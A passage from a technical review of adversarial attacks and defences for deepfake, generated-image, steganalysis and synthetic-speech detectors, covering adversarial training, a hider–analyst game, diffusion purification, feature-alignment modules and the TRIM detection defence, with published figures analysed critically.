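On data similar to the training data, attacks computed on other detectors succeeded much less often when the training perturbations came from several detectors instead of one. Training on more attacks also helps, but mainly against those attacks. Serrano and colleagues trained detectors on two of three attacks and tested them on the third. When computed on the same design, the third attack succeeded in 30% to 36% of cases, compared with 72% to nearly 100% against undefended detectors and 1.1% when training included all three attacks.

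The averages hide a difference between detectors. After adversarial training on all three attacks from several detectors, FGSM still succeeded in 19.4% of cases against the detector that reads high-frequency residuals, and FPBA succeeded in 21.4% against the one that reads the phase of the frequency spectrum. No attack succeeded more than 6.8% of the time against the other three detectors. Two detectors are too few to establish a pattern, but this is what we'd expect if faint traces are harder to protect than larger visual cues.

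On the new dataset, the defence barely changed the attack's success rate or raised it. However, that rate includes images that the detectors would have got wrong without the attack. The undefended detectors had an average AUC of only 0.798 on clean images from Celeb-DF-V2, so such errors account for some of the 53%. Adversarial training raised that AUC slightly, to between 0.817 and 0.829, which makes the lack of added robustness more striking.

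Even in the columns for the new dataset, the attacker's and defender's detectors were all trained on FaceForensics++, and only the images under attack came from elsewhere. The experiment therefore measures whether the defence works on unfamiliar images, not whether it resists an attacker with different training data. A real attacker who had to train a substitute on other data might do worse than these figures suggest.

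Serrano and colleagues also report the relative reduction in the success rate, which is sometimes inconsistent with the average success rates. For PGD training on the new dataset, the average success rate rises from 53.0% to 58.4%, yet they report a reduction of 10.3%. Averaging the relative reductions for each detector could produce such a mismatch. They conclude that adversarial training is necessary but insufficient when attacker and defender differ. The results support the claim that it is insufficient, but the study can't show that it is necessary because it doesn't test any other kind of defence.

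### A game between hider and analyst

In steganalysis, the attacker is the person hiding a message. The hider takes an ordinary photograph, called the cover, and raises or lowers selected pixels by one grey level to encode the message, producing a stego image. Older methods choose pixels where changes are hard to detect statistically, such as those in textured areas. When analysts began to use neural networks, hiders also began to use the gradients of those networks. In a fraction β of the pixels, they favour changes that also make the network more likely to classify the image as a cover.

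An analyst can retrain the network on such images, but the hider can then choose a different β. Shi, Tondi and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-based Steganalysis and Parametric Adversarial Embedding*, modelled this as a game in which each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. The hider chooses a β for embedding. The analyst chooses a β and trains a detector to separate covers from stego images made with it. At β = 0, both sides use the ordinary methods.

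The analyst wants to minimise the total error

P_e = ½ × ( P_fa + P_md )

where P_fa is the false-alarm rate, the share of covers that the detector calls stego, and P_md is the miss rate, the share of stego images that it calls covers. The hider cares only about raising the miss rate. One side's gain is therefore not exactly the other's loss, which generally makes a game harder to solve. But the false-alarm rate depends only on the detector and not on what the hider does. Against any given detector, the β that maximises the miss rate also maximises the total error. Shi and colleagues could therefore treat the game as zero-sum, with the hider trying to raise P_e and the analyst trying to lower it, and solve it by linear programming.

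They measured the error rates on 10,000 photographs of 512 × 512 pixels, with messages of 0.4 bits per pixel. They trained a separate network for each of 21 values of β, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and tested every network against every β. The table shows the total error in per cent for the most important choices.

| Hider's β | Detector trained at β = 0 | Trained at 0.05 | Trained at 0.10 | Trained at 0.50 |
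|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.9 | 26.3 | 50.5 | 50.0 |
| 0.05 | 39.0 | 26.7 | 42.7 | 49.9 |
| 0.10 | 54.7 | 27.1 | 20.1 | 49.6 |
| 0.75 | 58.7 | 37.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

When the hider and the detector both use ordinary methods, the detector's total error is 20.9%. If the hider switches to adversarial embedding with β = 0.75, the ordinary detector misses 99.6% of the stego images and its total error rises to 58.7%, which is worse than guessing. But a detector trained at β = 0.50 makes almost no mistakes on the same images. Strong adversarial embedding evidently leaves its own trace, which is much easier to detect than the ordinary method's.

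However, the detector trained at 0.50 misses all ordinary stego images, so the hider can go back to the old method. Even the detector trained at 0.10 misses 96.8% of them. These detectors never saw ordinary stego images in training and learned to recognise only the marks of the attack. The detector trained at 0.05 is a compromise, with an error between 26% and 38% whatever the hider does.

### The equilibrium

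No pair of single choices is stable in this game, because one side always has a reason to switch. In the Nash equilibrium, both sides choose at random, with probabilities set so that neither can do better by changing only its own. The hider uses β = 0 with probability 0.476, β = 0.05 with probability 0.140 and β = 0.75 with probability 0.384. The analyst uses the detectors trained at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.50 with probabilities 0.812, 0.040 and 0.148.

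The figures in the table make it possible to check this. Against the hider's mixture, the detector trained at 0.05 has an expected error of

0.476 × 26.3 + 0.140 × 26.7 + 0.384 × 37.8 ≈ 30.8%

The same calculation for the detectors trained at 0.10 and 0.50 also gives 30.8%, so the analyst gains nothing by favouring one of them. The ordinary detector would do worse, at about 38%. The hider's ability to use gradients raises the analyst's error rate by about ten percentage points compared with the ordinary case, and raises the share of missed messages from 24.0% to 42.9%.

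An analyst limited to one detector would choose the one trained at 0.05, which has a worst-case error of 37.8%. Much of the apparent seven-point improvement from randomising comes from the coarse steps in β. When Shi and colleagues repeated the experiment with more values below 0.2, where the error changes fastest, a single detector trained at 0.06 limited the error to 32.1%, and the equilibrium was only slightly better at 29.0%. In this version, the hider uses the ordinary method 77% of the time and β = 0.9 otherwise, while the analyst alternates between detectors trained at 0.05 and 0.06.

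### What an equilibrium does and does not promise

In the game with steps of 0.05, an analyst who follows the equilibrium has an expected error of at most 30.8% against any of the 21 values of β, even if the hider knows the probabilities. This is a stronger kind of result than robustness to a fixed set of attacked images because it allows for the hider's best response, but it applies only to the choices included in the game.

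Randomising also helps only if the analyst keeps the outcome of each draw secret. If the hider could find out which detector was in use, the hider's best response would produce an error of 37.8% against the detector trained at 0.05 and about 50% against the other two, or 40% on average. That is worse than always using the detector trained at 0.05.

The total error also assumes that half of all images contain a message. At the equilibrium, the false-alarm rate is 18.7%. If one photograph in a thousand hid a message, the analyst would have to investigate about 187 innocent ones for every thousand checked, and would still miss the real one 43% of the time. (The ordinary detector, with a false-alarm rate of about 18%, has nearly the same problem.)

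The most important restriction is that the hider always uses the gradients of the ordinary detector. Shi and colleagues assume that the hider knows this detector's design and training images, so the hider could also train copies of the retrained detectors and use their gradients. In a zero-sum game, giving one side more options can move the equilibrium error only in that side's favor, which is up for the hider and down for the analyst. A realistic contest would give both sides more options, so the true value could be above or below 30.8%.

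Shi and colleagues also trained a single detector on a mixture of stego images in the equilibrium proportions (3,252 made with β = 0.05, 120 with 0.10 and 628 with 0.50), as an alternative to having the analyst choose among detectors at random. Its error against the hider's equilibrium mixture was 20.7%, about the same as with no adversarial embedding. A detector trained on equal numbers of images from all 21 values had an error of 26.0%. With the finer steps in β, the advantage nearly disappeared, as the error was 28.8%, compared with 29.0% at the equilibrium.

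The 20.7% is therefore optimistic, and it also depends on the hider not reacting. A hider who knew about the new detector would look for the values of β it handled worst. Shi and colleagues point this out and suggest a larger game in which both sides choose whole mixtures. They left it for future work because every mixture would require training another network.

### Attackers can train robust surrogates too

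An attacker can respond to adversarial training by training a substitute detector, or surrogate, in the same way and using it to make new adversarial images. Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* that this makes adversarial training less effective in the long run.

In an attack that Abdullah and colleagues published in 2024, the attacker adjusts the image generator until a surrogate detector classifies its pictures as real, rather than adding noise to the pixels. Abdullah and colleagues recommended training detectors on such images as an immediate remedy, but an attacker can respond by adjusting the generator against a surrogate trained the same way.

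The objection doesn't apply to a truly robust detector, because if no perturbation within the budget changes the answer, the attacker's choice of surrogate makes no difference. It does matter when a detector has learned to cope only with particular attacks, and the successful experiments in this section show no more than that. For Abdullah's attack, the objection matters even if the detector is robust in this sense, because an image from an adjusted generator isn't a small perturbation of anything.

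The attacker faces some of the same difficulties as the defender. PGD training at 8/255 made several detectors of generated images collapse to giving the same answer for every image, and such a detector would be of little help as a surrogate for computing an attack. But the attacker can choose training that works, such as the mixed attacks that Serrano and colleagues used. Neither they nor Shi and colleagues computed attacks on a retrained detector, although both groups had suitable detectors after their experiments.

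Shahjahan and colleagues tested D³, a recent detector based on CLIP, on the attacked images of Abdullah and colleagues. Its accuracy was 78.8% when the attack used an ordinary surrogate and 75.2% when it used an adversarially trained one of the same type. This doesn't show whether a robust surrogate defeats a robust detector, because the difference is small and D³ had not been adversarially trained. Unfamiliar generators could account for D³'s errors on the attacked images, since it also scored between 68.6% and 89.3% on images from customised generators that nobody had adjusted to fool a detector.

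Shahjahan and colleagues respond to the objection by not using adversarial training. They extended D³, which compares each image with a copy cut into shuffled patches. They rotated the patches at random and added features from a noise residual and statistics that describe the shape of a distribution, including how heavy its tails are. They argue that current attacks mainly change what a picture shows and its simpler statistics, and leave these finer properties unchanged. Accuracy on attacked images rose from 81.9% to 97.15%.

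The 81.9% comes from attacked images made with StyleCLIP, a tool for editing generated pictures. But the original D³ scored 80.8% on StyleCLIP images without any attack, so it apparently struggled with StyleCLIP rather than with the attack. The improved version was trained on ordinary StyleCLIP images, which could explain much of the gain. Shahjahan and colleagues also left out attacks that add noise to the pixels, arguing that they reduce image quality, and the attack they used predates their new features. An attacker who knows about those features could include them in a surrogate, just as an attacker can copy adversarial training.

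## What do manifold-based defences do to the trace, and can they be made to keep it?

A manifold-based defence replaces each incoming picture with a similar one that is plausible under a model of clean images. This replaces the fine detail that a forensic detector reads, so a defence that completely removes the perturbation can also remove the trace the detector needs.

### Four ways to find a plausible image

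The simplest version uses an autoencoder. Its encoder E reduces the picture x to a small array, and its decoder D expands the array into the cleaned picture, D(E(x)). The array can't hold everything, and the autoencoder is usually trained to minimise the squared error between input and output. Dropping a trace of ±1 grey level adds an error of 1 per pixel. Misplacing an edge with a contrast of 100 levels adds 10,000 at each affected pixel, or an average of 100 per pixel over the whole picture if 1% of pixels are affected. The autoencoder therefore uses its capacity for edges and drops the trace along with the perturbation.

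Another version uses the generator G of a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of numbers z into a picture. The defence searches for the list that comes closest to the input,

z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖²

and passes G(z*) to the classifier. For a detector of generated images this is self-defeating, because the cleaned version of every photograph is itself a generated image.

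A deep image prior needs no training images at all. The defender takes a convolutional network f with random weights θ, feeds it a fixed random input z, and adjusts the weights until the output resembles the picture:

minimise over θ ‖f(z; θ) − x‖²

Networks of this kind reproduce large shapes first and pixel-level noise last, so stopping early leaves out most of the perturbation but also most of any trace that looks like noise.

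Gandhi and Jain (2020) tried this defence on deepfake detectors in *Adversarial Perturbations Fool Deepfake Detectors*. On a sample of 100 images, accuracy was 95% on perturbed deepfakes that had fooled the original detector and 98% in the other cases. Those detectors probably relied on evidence coarse enough to survive the reconstruction, so the result is weak evidence about detectors that read sensor noise or compression traces. The perturbations were also designed to fool the detector without the defence.

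Most current work uses diffusion purification. The defender first adds noise to the picture x₀, in an amount that depends on a chosen step t:

x_t = √ᾱ_t × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) × noise

The noise is an independent random value for each pixel, with a standard deviation of 1. The factor ᾱ_t is the product (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)…(1 − β_t), where the small numbers β form the noise schedule. A diffusion model then works back to step 0, one step at a time:

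x_{t−1} = ( x_t − β_t / √(1 − ᾱ_t) × predicted noise ) / √(1 − β_t) + √β_t × fresh noise

In each step, the model predicts the noise in the picture, subtracts a small part of it, restores the contrast and, except in the last step, adds a little new noise. The strength of the purification depends on t.

### How early the trace fades

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) introduced a common schedule in which the noise variance, β, rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. The model works with pixel values from −1 to 1, so one unit equals 127.5 grey levels. At step 1, the noise has a standard deviation of √0.0001 = 0.01 units, or about 1.3 grey levels. The first step alone therefore adds noise slightly larger than a typical camera fingerprint.

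Noise alone doesn't make the fingerprint unreadable, because the correlation test averages it away over a million pixels. The denoising does more harm. Suppose that an ideal denoiser knows how much fine grain photographs contain, but not the pattern of any particular camera. Let g be the standard deviation of the photograph's own grain, including the fingerprint, and σ that of the added noise. The denoiser can't tell the two apart at a single pixel, so its best estimate keeps the same share of everything it finds there:

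share kept = g² / (g² + σ²)

The photograph in the earlier example had a fingerprint of ±1 level and random grain of 5 levels, so g² = 26. The next table applies the formula to that photograph, with the noise measured after the contrast is restored.

| Step t (of 1,000) | Added noise σ, in grey levels | Share of the fingerprint kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 94% |
| 10 | 5.6 | 46% |
| 50 | 22 | 5% |
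| 100 | 43 | 1.4% |

A picture with less grain loses its fingerprint sooner. If the fingerprint were the only grain in the picture, an ideal denoiser would leave 3% of it after purification from step 10. Real diffusion models are not ideal denoisers, so these figures are only a guide to how quickly the trace fades.

Lowering the detector's threshold to suit the weaker fingerprint wouldn't help against an attacker who had subtracted half of the pattern. The denoiser would shrink the original and the tampered fingerprint by the same factor, so the tampered one would still be half as strong as the original. Purification is useful when the perturbation looks less natural than the signal it disturbs, but here the two look the same.

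### Why the original trace does not come back

A denoiser can restore a missing stretch of a cat's outline because outlines follow rules that it learned from other pictures. A camera fingerprint follows no such rules because it is an accident of manufacture, and nothing else in the photograph indicates which pixels should be slightly brighter. The fresh noise in each step gives the cleaned picture plausible new grain, but this grain is unrelated to the sensor that took the photograph.

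The gaps that a second JPEG save leaves in a histogram follow a rule that depends on the step sizes of both saves, which differ from file to file. Because the JPEG transform preserves the size of a change, pixel noise of 5.6 levels also moves each coefficient by about 5.6, which is more than the spacing of 5 between the values left by the first save in the earlier example. To restore the gaps, the diffusion model would have to detect the old step size through this noise and move every coefficient back to the right multiple of it. Training a model to make pictures look right does little to reward this.

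Purification can also add a trace. Its denoising steps are the last steps a diffusion model takes to generate an image, so a purified photograph is partly the output of an image generator. Autoencoders have the same problem. AEROBLADE flags images that a generator's autoencoder reproduces well, so it is likely to flag a photograph that has just passed through one.

The separation limit applies to any purifier either way, because the purifier and detector together form another classifier. Purification also removes the trace, which is why forgers can use it as counter-forensics.

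### Accuracy on unattacked images

When Jiang and colleagues applied diffusion purification to unattacked images, detection accuracy fell to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE, where 50% is chance. They don't state which generator or purification strength they used for these figures.

The attacked images came in 12 sets, one for each combination of three detectors and four generators. Each set held 1,000 photographs and 1,000 generated images, all perturbed. Purification started from 1% to 10% of the full schedule, which on the common schedule means noise of about 6 to 43 grey levels. In most settings, accuracy stayed near 50% at every noise strength.

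Jiang and colleagues purified each set with the generator that had made its fake images, to give the defence the most suitable model. This would help an object classifier, but here the photographs also passed through the generator whose marks the detector was meant to find. A purifier unrelated to the generator might have blurred the difference between the two classes less, but they didn't test one.

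They give two reasons for the failure. One is that purification removes the reconstruction residual, which the results on unattacked images support. The other is that the attack was already resistant to purification, because it was computed through a similar process of adding and removing noise. The second reason could hold for DIRE, whose reconstruction runs the whole diffusion process. It fits LaRE², which uses a single noise prediction, less well, and it doesn't fit AEROBLADE, which uses no diffusion. The attack also wasn't computed through the purifier itself. The loss of the residual is enough to explain the results.

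Zhang and colleagues found much the same with four detectors that don't rely on reconstruction. They tested two purifiers, DiffPure and TPAP, and a simpler filter, feature squeezing. DiffPure is the original diffusion purification method. TPAP adversarially trains a second network with a one-step attack until it overfits, then alters each test image by running the same attack against that network. Feature squeezing reduces the number of colours, blurs the image and compares the detector's outputs before and after.

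The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Attacked" is the average over six attacks, all but one of them limited to 8/255.

| Detector and dataset | No defence, clean | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, attacked | TPAP, clean | TPAP, attacked | Squeezing, clean | Squeezing, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot, ProGAN | 99.9 | 53.4 | 53.9 | 52.8 | 50.8 | 98.4 | 36.3 |
| UnivFD, ProGAN | 98.8 | 62.5 | 61.4 | 71.3 | 77.8 | 98.6 | 25.4 |
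| FreqNet, ProGAN | 95.8 | 49.8 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 52.3 | 90.3 | 49.4 |
| NPR, ProGAN | 95.7 | 53.6 | 53.5 | 51.7 | 51.5 | 81.3 | 28.5 |
| CNNSpot, GenImage | 95.5 | 66.9 | 61.0 | 52.3 | 51.2 | 83.1 | 40.2 |
| UnivFD, GenImage | 91.8 | 60.7 | 57.4 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 90.8 | 8.3 |
| FreqNet, GenImage | 95.8 | 50.6 | 51.1 | 51.8 | 50.6 | 95.2 | 41.9 |
| NPR, GenImage | 95.4 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 55.9 | 54.8 | 72.8 | 42.0 |

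With DiffPure, the detectors' scores on attacked and clean images were within six percentage points of each other in every row, so the purifier removed most of the attack's effect. It also removed most of the evidence that the detectors use. The two detectors that concentrate on fine detail, FreqNet and NPR, scored between 49.8% and 53.6% on clean images after purification. UnivFD, which uses CLIP's features, scored slightly above 60%, as one would expect if part of its evidence lay in what the picture shows.

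TPAP's result for UnivFD on ProGAN looks better, with 98.7% accuracy on images attacked with PGD, but accuracy on unattacked images was only 71.3%. The attack apparently changed the images in a way that helped TPAP produce the right answer. An attacker who noticed this could submit unperturbed forgeries, so the accuracy on unattacked images is the better measure of the defence.

The comparison includes no attack designed with knowledge of any of these three defences. Such an attack is hardly needed against DiffPure and TPAP, which usually leave the detector performing close to chance even without it.

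### Milder filters

Feature squeezing preserved clean accuracy far better than the purifiers, but often did not stop the attack. With it, CNNSpot on ProGAN still classified 98.0% of images correctly under PGD, but only 0.4% under AutoAttack. Across all eight rows, accuracy under AutoAttack never exceeded 26%. Zhang and colleagues add that earlier research had shown feature squeezing to fail against adaptive attacks.

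Ordinary image processing gives similar results. In *Active Adversarial Noise Suppression for Image Forgery Localization*, Peng, Tan and colleagues (2025) applied JPEG compression, resizing, median filtering and Gaussian noise to attacked photographs at several strengths. They then passed the photographs to a forgery localisation network, which marks each pixel as original or forged.

None of the four filters helped noticeably at any strength against FGSM, the one-step attack. All of them helped somewhat against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which makes smaller changes, but the masks remained far worse than on unattacked forgeries.

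A filter that acts on every pixel in the same way can be adjusted only in strength. If the trace and the perturbation have similar size and frequency, no setting removes the perturbation and keeps the trace. To do better, a defence needs other information to tell them apart.

### Aligning features instead of pixels

Peng and colleagues took that information from the localisation network. They compared 500 pairs of attacked and unattacked forgeries. The two groups overlapped almost completely when plotted by their pixel values, but formed separate clusters when plotted by the network's internal features. Peng and colleagues concluded that a defence should repair the features rather than the pixels, and that earlier defences based on GANs and diffusion models were designed for classification and don't preserve subtle traces of tampering.

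Their adversarial noise suppression module (ANSM) is a network that takes in an image x and calculates a correction S(x). The defender adds the correction to the image and passes the sum to the localisation network, which stays unchanged:

cleaned image = clip( x + S(x) )

The module learns in two stages. The first, feature alignment, needs pairs of images, each consisting of a forgery and its attacked copy. For every pair, the defender runs the original forgery and the cleaned copy through the frozen localisation network and records the features in its middle layers. Each layer has many channels, and each channel is a small map of where in the image a certain pattern occurs. A softmax function rescales each map so that its values add up to 1, like a probability distribution. The loss is the average difference between the two sets of maps:

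L_align = average over layers and channels of KL( map from cleaned copy ‖ map from original )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Aligning the first third of the network's layers gave weak protection. Aligning the last third protected well but caused a larger drop in performance on unattacked forgeries. Aligning the middle third was the best compromise.

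The second stage, mask-guided refinement, works with the finished mask. The defender cleans both the attacked copy and the original, and trains the module so that both lead to the mask M that the network had drawn for the original before any cleaning:

L_refine = L( mask from cleaned original, M ) + L( mask from cleaned copy, M )

Here L is a weighted sum of two standard measures of how far a predicted mask is from its target. Peng and colleagues use the network's own mask as M, rather than the true one, because a module trained to match the true mask could learn to correct the network's ordinary mistakes on the training images, and those corrections might not carry over to new images.

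The next table shows what each stage contributes for two localisation networks, IF-OSN and CoDE. The figures give residual performance, which is mask quality as a percentage of what the same network achieves on unattacked forgeries without the module. Pixel reconstruction trains the same module to minimise the pixel-by-pixel difference between the cleaned copy and the original.

| Training of the module | IF-OSN, unattacked | IF-OSN, FGSM | CoDE, unattacked | CoDE, FGSM |
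|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel reconstruction | 87.0 | 49.3 | 95.1 | 50.6 |
| Feature alignment only | 87.5 | 89.4 | 93.6 | 91.1 |
| Mask refinement only | 85.0 | 42.6 | 77.4 | 56.1 |
| Feature alignment, then refinement | 94.0 | 99.2 | 94.7 | 99.7 |

The difference between the first two rows is the most useful result for manifold-based defences in general. Both modules have the same design and do about equally well on unattacked forgeries. But a small pixel error is weak evidence that a module has kept the detail the network reads, and training on the features targets that detail directly.

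Peng and colleagues trained the module on one dataset and one attack, FGSM with a budget of 3/255. They tested it on four other datasets and six attacks, five of which had budgets of 1 to 3 grey levels. The six attacks reduced CoDE to between 2.6% and 24.3% of its original performance, and the module restored it to between 94.7% and 99.7%. With the module applied to unattacked forgeries, the four localisation networks in the study kept between 94.3% and 99.3% of their performance on average.

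Some of the results are too good, however, because an attack followed by a repair shouldn't make a forgery easier to find. On the CASIAv1 dataset, the cleaned FGSM images gave better masks than the original forgeries, with residual performance between 106% and 117% for the four networks. Cleaned versions of the unattacked forgeries reached only 93% to 104%.

This is probably because the FGSM attack uses the true mask to calculate its perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about where the forged region is. A module trained on such perturbations can learn to read the location from them. The Carlini-Wagner attack aims for an empty mask and doesn't use the true one, and residual performance against it on CASIAv1 was only about 90% to 105%. Even this attack may reveal something about the location, because it has to change the image mainly where the network would otherwise report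 a forgery. A simple check would be to compute the FGSM perturbation from a false mask and see whether the module then leads the network to the wrong region.

All six attacks had full access to the localisation network but did not account for the module. Peng and colleagues call this a white-box setting, but the attacks weren't adaptive. The module is an ordinary neural network, so an attacker with a copy could compute gradients through the module and network together without any special technique. The training and test images were all forgeries, so it is unknown whether the module makes the network report forged regions in untouched photographs.

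### Letting the detector set the strength

A defender can also accept that strong purification destroys the trace and apply it only where it seems necessary. Kayhan and Yan (2026) do this for speech recordings in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*. Their detectors recognise synthetic speech by faint marks that the synthesis leaves in the sound.

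Kayhan and Yan's purifier began as an image model, so they turn each recording into a spectrogram (a picture of how loud each frequency is at each moment) and cut it into square windows of the size the model takes. After purification, they convert the spectrogram back into sound using the original recording's phase (the timing of the waves, which the spectrogram leaves out). They fine-tuned the model on 55,001 windows from both genuine and synthetic speech. Earlier purifiers for speech recognition were trained only on natural speech, so they would tend to remove the marks of synthesis.

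The defence first purifies each recording v lightly and measures how far the detector's score s drops. A high score means the detector classifies the speech as genuine.

gap = s(v) − s(lightly purified v)

On unattacked recordings the gap is usually small. The defender measures the gap's mean μ and standard deviation on these recordings and sets the threshold γ standard deviations above the mean, with γ chosen in advance. If a recording's gap is below the threshold, the detector's judgement of the unpurified recording stands. If the gap is larger, the defence purifies the recording much more strongly, and the detector judges the result.

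Kayhan and Yan explain why attacked recordings react more by pointing out that adding noise shrinks the distance between an attacked recording and its clean version by the factor √ᾱ_t from the diffusion formula. But the same factor applies to the distance between a genuine and a synthetic recording, so it can't explain why one difference disappears and the other survives. The shrinkage is also small. The running times imply purifications of about 40 to 60 steps, at which the common schedule shrinks the distance by only 1% to 2%. The measured gaps differ clearly between attacked and unattacked recordings, so the effect is real even if the formula doesn't account for it. Perhaps the perturbations depend on an exact pattern that any random change disturbs.

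Kayhan and Yan tested the method on three detectors, using 600 synthetic and 600 genuine recordings. The table shows the equal error rates they report, in per cent. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses fakes and rejects genuine recordings at the same rate. The attacked columns are averages over two versions of PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

| Detector | No defence, clean | No defence, attacked | Same strength for all, clean | Same strength for all, attacked | Detector-guided, clean | Detector-guided, attacked |
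|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.2 | 52.6 | 4.1 | 8.4 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| RawGAT-ST | 1.3 | 22.7 | 3.2 | 8.1 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| Res-TSSDNet | 2.2 | 48.7 | 4.5 | 25.2 | 2.8 | 18.8 |

Even when applied at the same strength to every recording, purification did far less damage here than in the image studies. One reason could be that the purifier was fine-tuned on synthetic speech. It also left the phase untouched, which may have preserved marks of synthesis. Evidence of synthesis may also be stronger in audio than in images. The experiments don't separate these explanations, but fine-tuning an image purifier on both photographs and generated images would be a simple way to test the first.

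The guided version does better because it leaves most genuine recordings alone, as a comparison on separate development data shows. For AASIST, purifying every recording from step 280 gave an error rate of 6.3% on clean data and 24.4% under one of the PGD attacks. Purifying only the flagged recordings from the same step reduced these rates to 2.3% and 9.3%. The two versions mostly treated the attacked fakes the same way, so the improvement under attack came mainly from the genuine recordings, which were not perturbed.

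Kayhan and Yan chose one setting per detector for all three attacks, so that the defence wouldn't depend on knowing which attack to expect. But they chose it by its average performance against those same attacks on the development data, so results against an unfamiliar attack could be worse. Simple filters were less consistent. Reducing the precision of the sound samples lowered AASIST's error rate under attack to 5.5%, but several filters made RawGAT-ST more vulnerable to the Carlini-Wagner attack than it was with no defence.

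Kayhan and Yan also tested their defence against an adaptive attack. The attack runs the complete defence on each recording but computes the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged, because the true gradient takes much more computation. It averages the gradient over eight random runs and repeats this 20 times. The table shows equal error rates in per cent for 120 synthetic and 120 genuine recordings, with each defence facing an attack adapted to it.

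| Defence | AASIST, clean | AASIST, attacked | RawGAT-ST, clean | RawGAT-ST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 64.2 | 0.8 | 23.3 |
| Reduced sample precision | 3.3 | 16.7 | 0.8 | 20.0 |
| Band-pass filter | 1.7 | 23.3 | 1.7 | 14.2 |
| Purification, same strength for all | 2.5 | 26.7 | 4.2 | 14.2 |
| Detector-guided purification | 0.0 | 25.0 | 0.8 | 13.3 |

Most of the guided version's advantage over uniform purification on attacked recordings disappears. The remaining differences, 1.7 and 0.8 percentage points, amount to two recordings and one recording out of 120. On AASIST, the crude reduction in sample precision did better against the attack than either purifier, though somewhat worse on clean recordings. The guided version still had the lowest error rates on clean recordings, because it leaves most of them unchanged.

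The attack succeeded mainly by keeping the gap just below the threshold. The defence flagged only about a third of the attacked recordings, compared with more than 90% when the attacker didn't know about it. Kayhan and Yan name this as the method's main weakness and suggest randomising the strength of the light purification or using several strengths.

A stronger attack would probably do better. The adaptive attack stopped after 20 rounds, while the ordinary attack with the same budget had used 100 to succeed in 73% of cases against the undefended RawGAT-ST. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that more rounds or more random runs could weaken their results further. An attacker also has alternatives to the approximate gradient. Jiang and colleagues attacked DIRE through its entire diffusion process with the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second equation backwards, so memory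 use doesn't grow with the number of steps.

The defence is also slow. On a workstation graphics card, it took an average of 8 to 15 seconds to process an unattacked recording and 31 to 52 seconds to process an attacked one. With Res-TSSDNet, the defence flagged 24% of unattacked recordings, so it would also put many genuine speakers' recordings through the strong purification it is meant to spare them.

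## Can a detector recognise attacked inputs instead of resisting them?

A detector that can't withstand an attack may still recognise one. It could then return no verdict, correct for the attack, or treat the attack as evidence of forgery.

Letting a detector answer "attacked" also loosens the separation limit. The limit comes from the image halfway between an authentic picture and a forged one, for which "authentic" and "forged" can both be wrong. "Attacked" is a correct answer for that image. But if the two pictures differ by no more than the attack budget ε, the attacker can turn the forgery into the authentic picture itself, which the detector has to accept. The extra answer can therefore at most double the budget that a detector withstands. For the ±1 fingerprint, the limit rises from half a grey level to one, still far below the usual budget of eight.

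Most attack software searches for any image that the classifier gets wrong, rather than one that reproduces the authentic picture. The result may be unlike the images the classifier normally receives.

### How far attacks move the features

Zhang and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on ProGAN, one on GenImage and one on photographs of dogs and cats. They attacked each with PGD at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and measured how far the network's features moved. At every budget, the features moved further in the two generated-image detectors than in the network for dogs and cats. Attacks that changed the network's answer caused most of this movement, and failed attacks moved the features much less.

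The comparison uses the raw length of the feature shift, so a network whose features have larger values will show larger shifts. Dividing by the length of the clean features, as Jiang and colleagues did for DIRE, would give a fairer comparison.

An analyst who receives an attacked image doesn't have the original, so they can't measure the shift directly. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for signs of it in the detector's output.

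### How TRIM works

The TRIM defence adds two checks to an ordinary detector and needs no further training. If either check flags an input, TRIM treats it as a successful attack and reverses the detector's label.

One check uses the entropy of the output. If p is the probability that the detector gives to "generated", the entropy is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The entropy of the detector's output is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 0.69 when both answers are equally likely. White-box attacks such as PGD keep raising the loss after the detector has erred, so the wrong answer usually ends up with a probability very close to 1. Black-box attacks tend to stop near the decision boundary, where the two probabilities are close to equal. TRIM accepts only inputs whose entropy falls between a lower and an upper bound.

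For CNNSpot, the entropy bounds are 10⁻¹⁵ and 0.1. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 0.1 corresponds to about 98% confidence, so TRIM reverses an answer that CNNSpot gives with 95% confidence. This odd rule works only because CNNSpot is usually much more confident than that on unattacked images.

If the entropy is acceptable, TRIM blurs the image slightly, crops it at random, mirrors it and runs the detector again. It then reverses the label if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two outputs exceeds a threshold, which is 1 for CNNSpot and UnivFD. Blurring and resizing would damage the traces that NPR and FreqNet read, so for those two detectors TRIM only mirrors the image. It also usually uses a much smaller threshold for them.

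A full-strength PGD attack on a generated portrait that CNNSpot normally recognises might reduce the probability of "generated" to 10⁻²⁰ (an invented figure, though the thresholds are the published ones). The entropy is then about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is below the lower bound, so TRIM changes the verdict from "real" back to "generated".

A gentler attack might stop at a probability of 0.001. The entropy is 0.008, within the bounds, so TRIM goes on to the altered copy. If the copy gets a probability of 0.70 for "generated", the divergence is

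0.999 × ln(0.999 / 0.30) + 0.001 × ln(0.001 / 0.70) ≈ 1.2

and TRIM again restores the correct label. If the copy gets only 0.60, the divergence is 0.91 and TRIM keeps the wrong answer, although the detector now classifies the copy correctly.

When the original answer is nearly certain, a divergence above 1 means that the detector's probability for that answer falls below about 37% on the altered copy. For CNNSpot and UnivFD, TRIM will therefore hardly ever reverse an answer that the detector repeats on the copy. Zhang and colleagues added the comparison because classifying the altered copies alone had left some attacked images misclassified, but with a threshold of 1 it can correct few of them.

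### Higher accuracy under attack than without one

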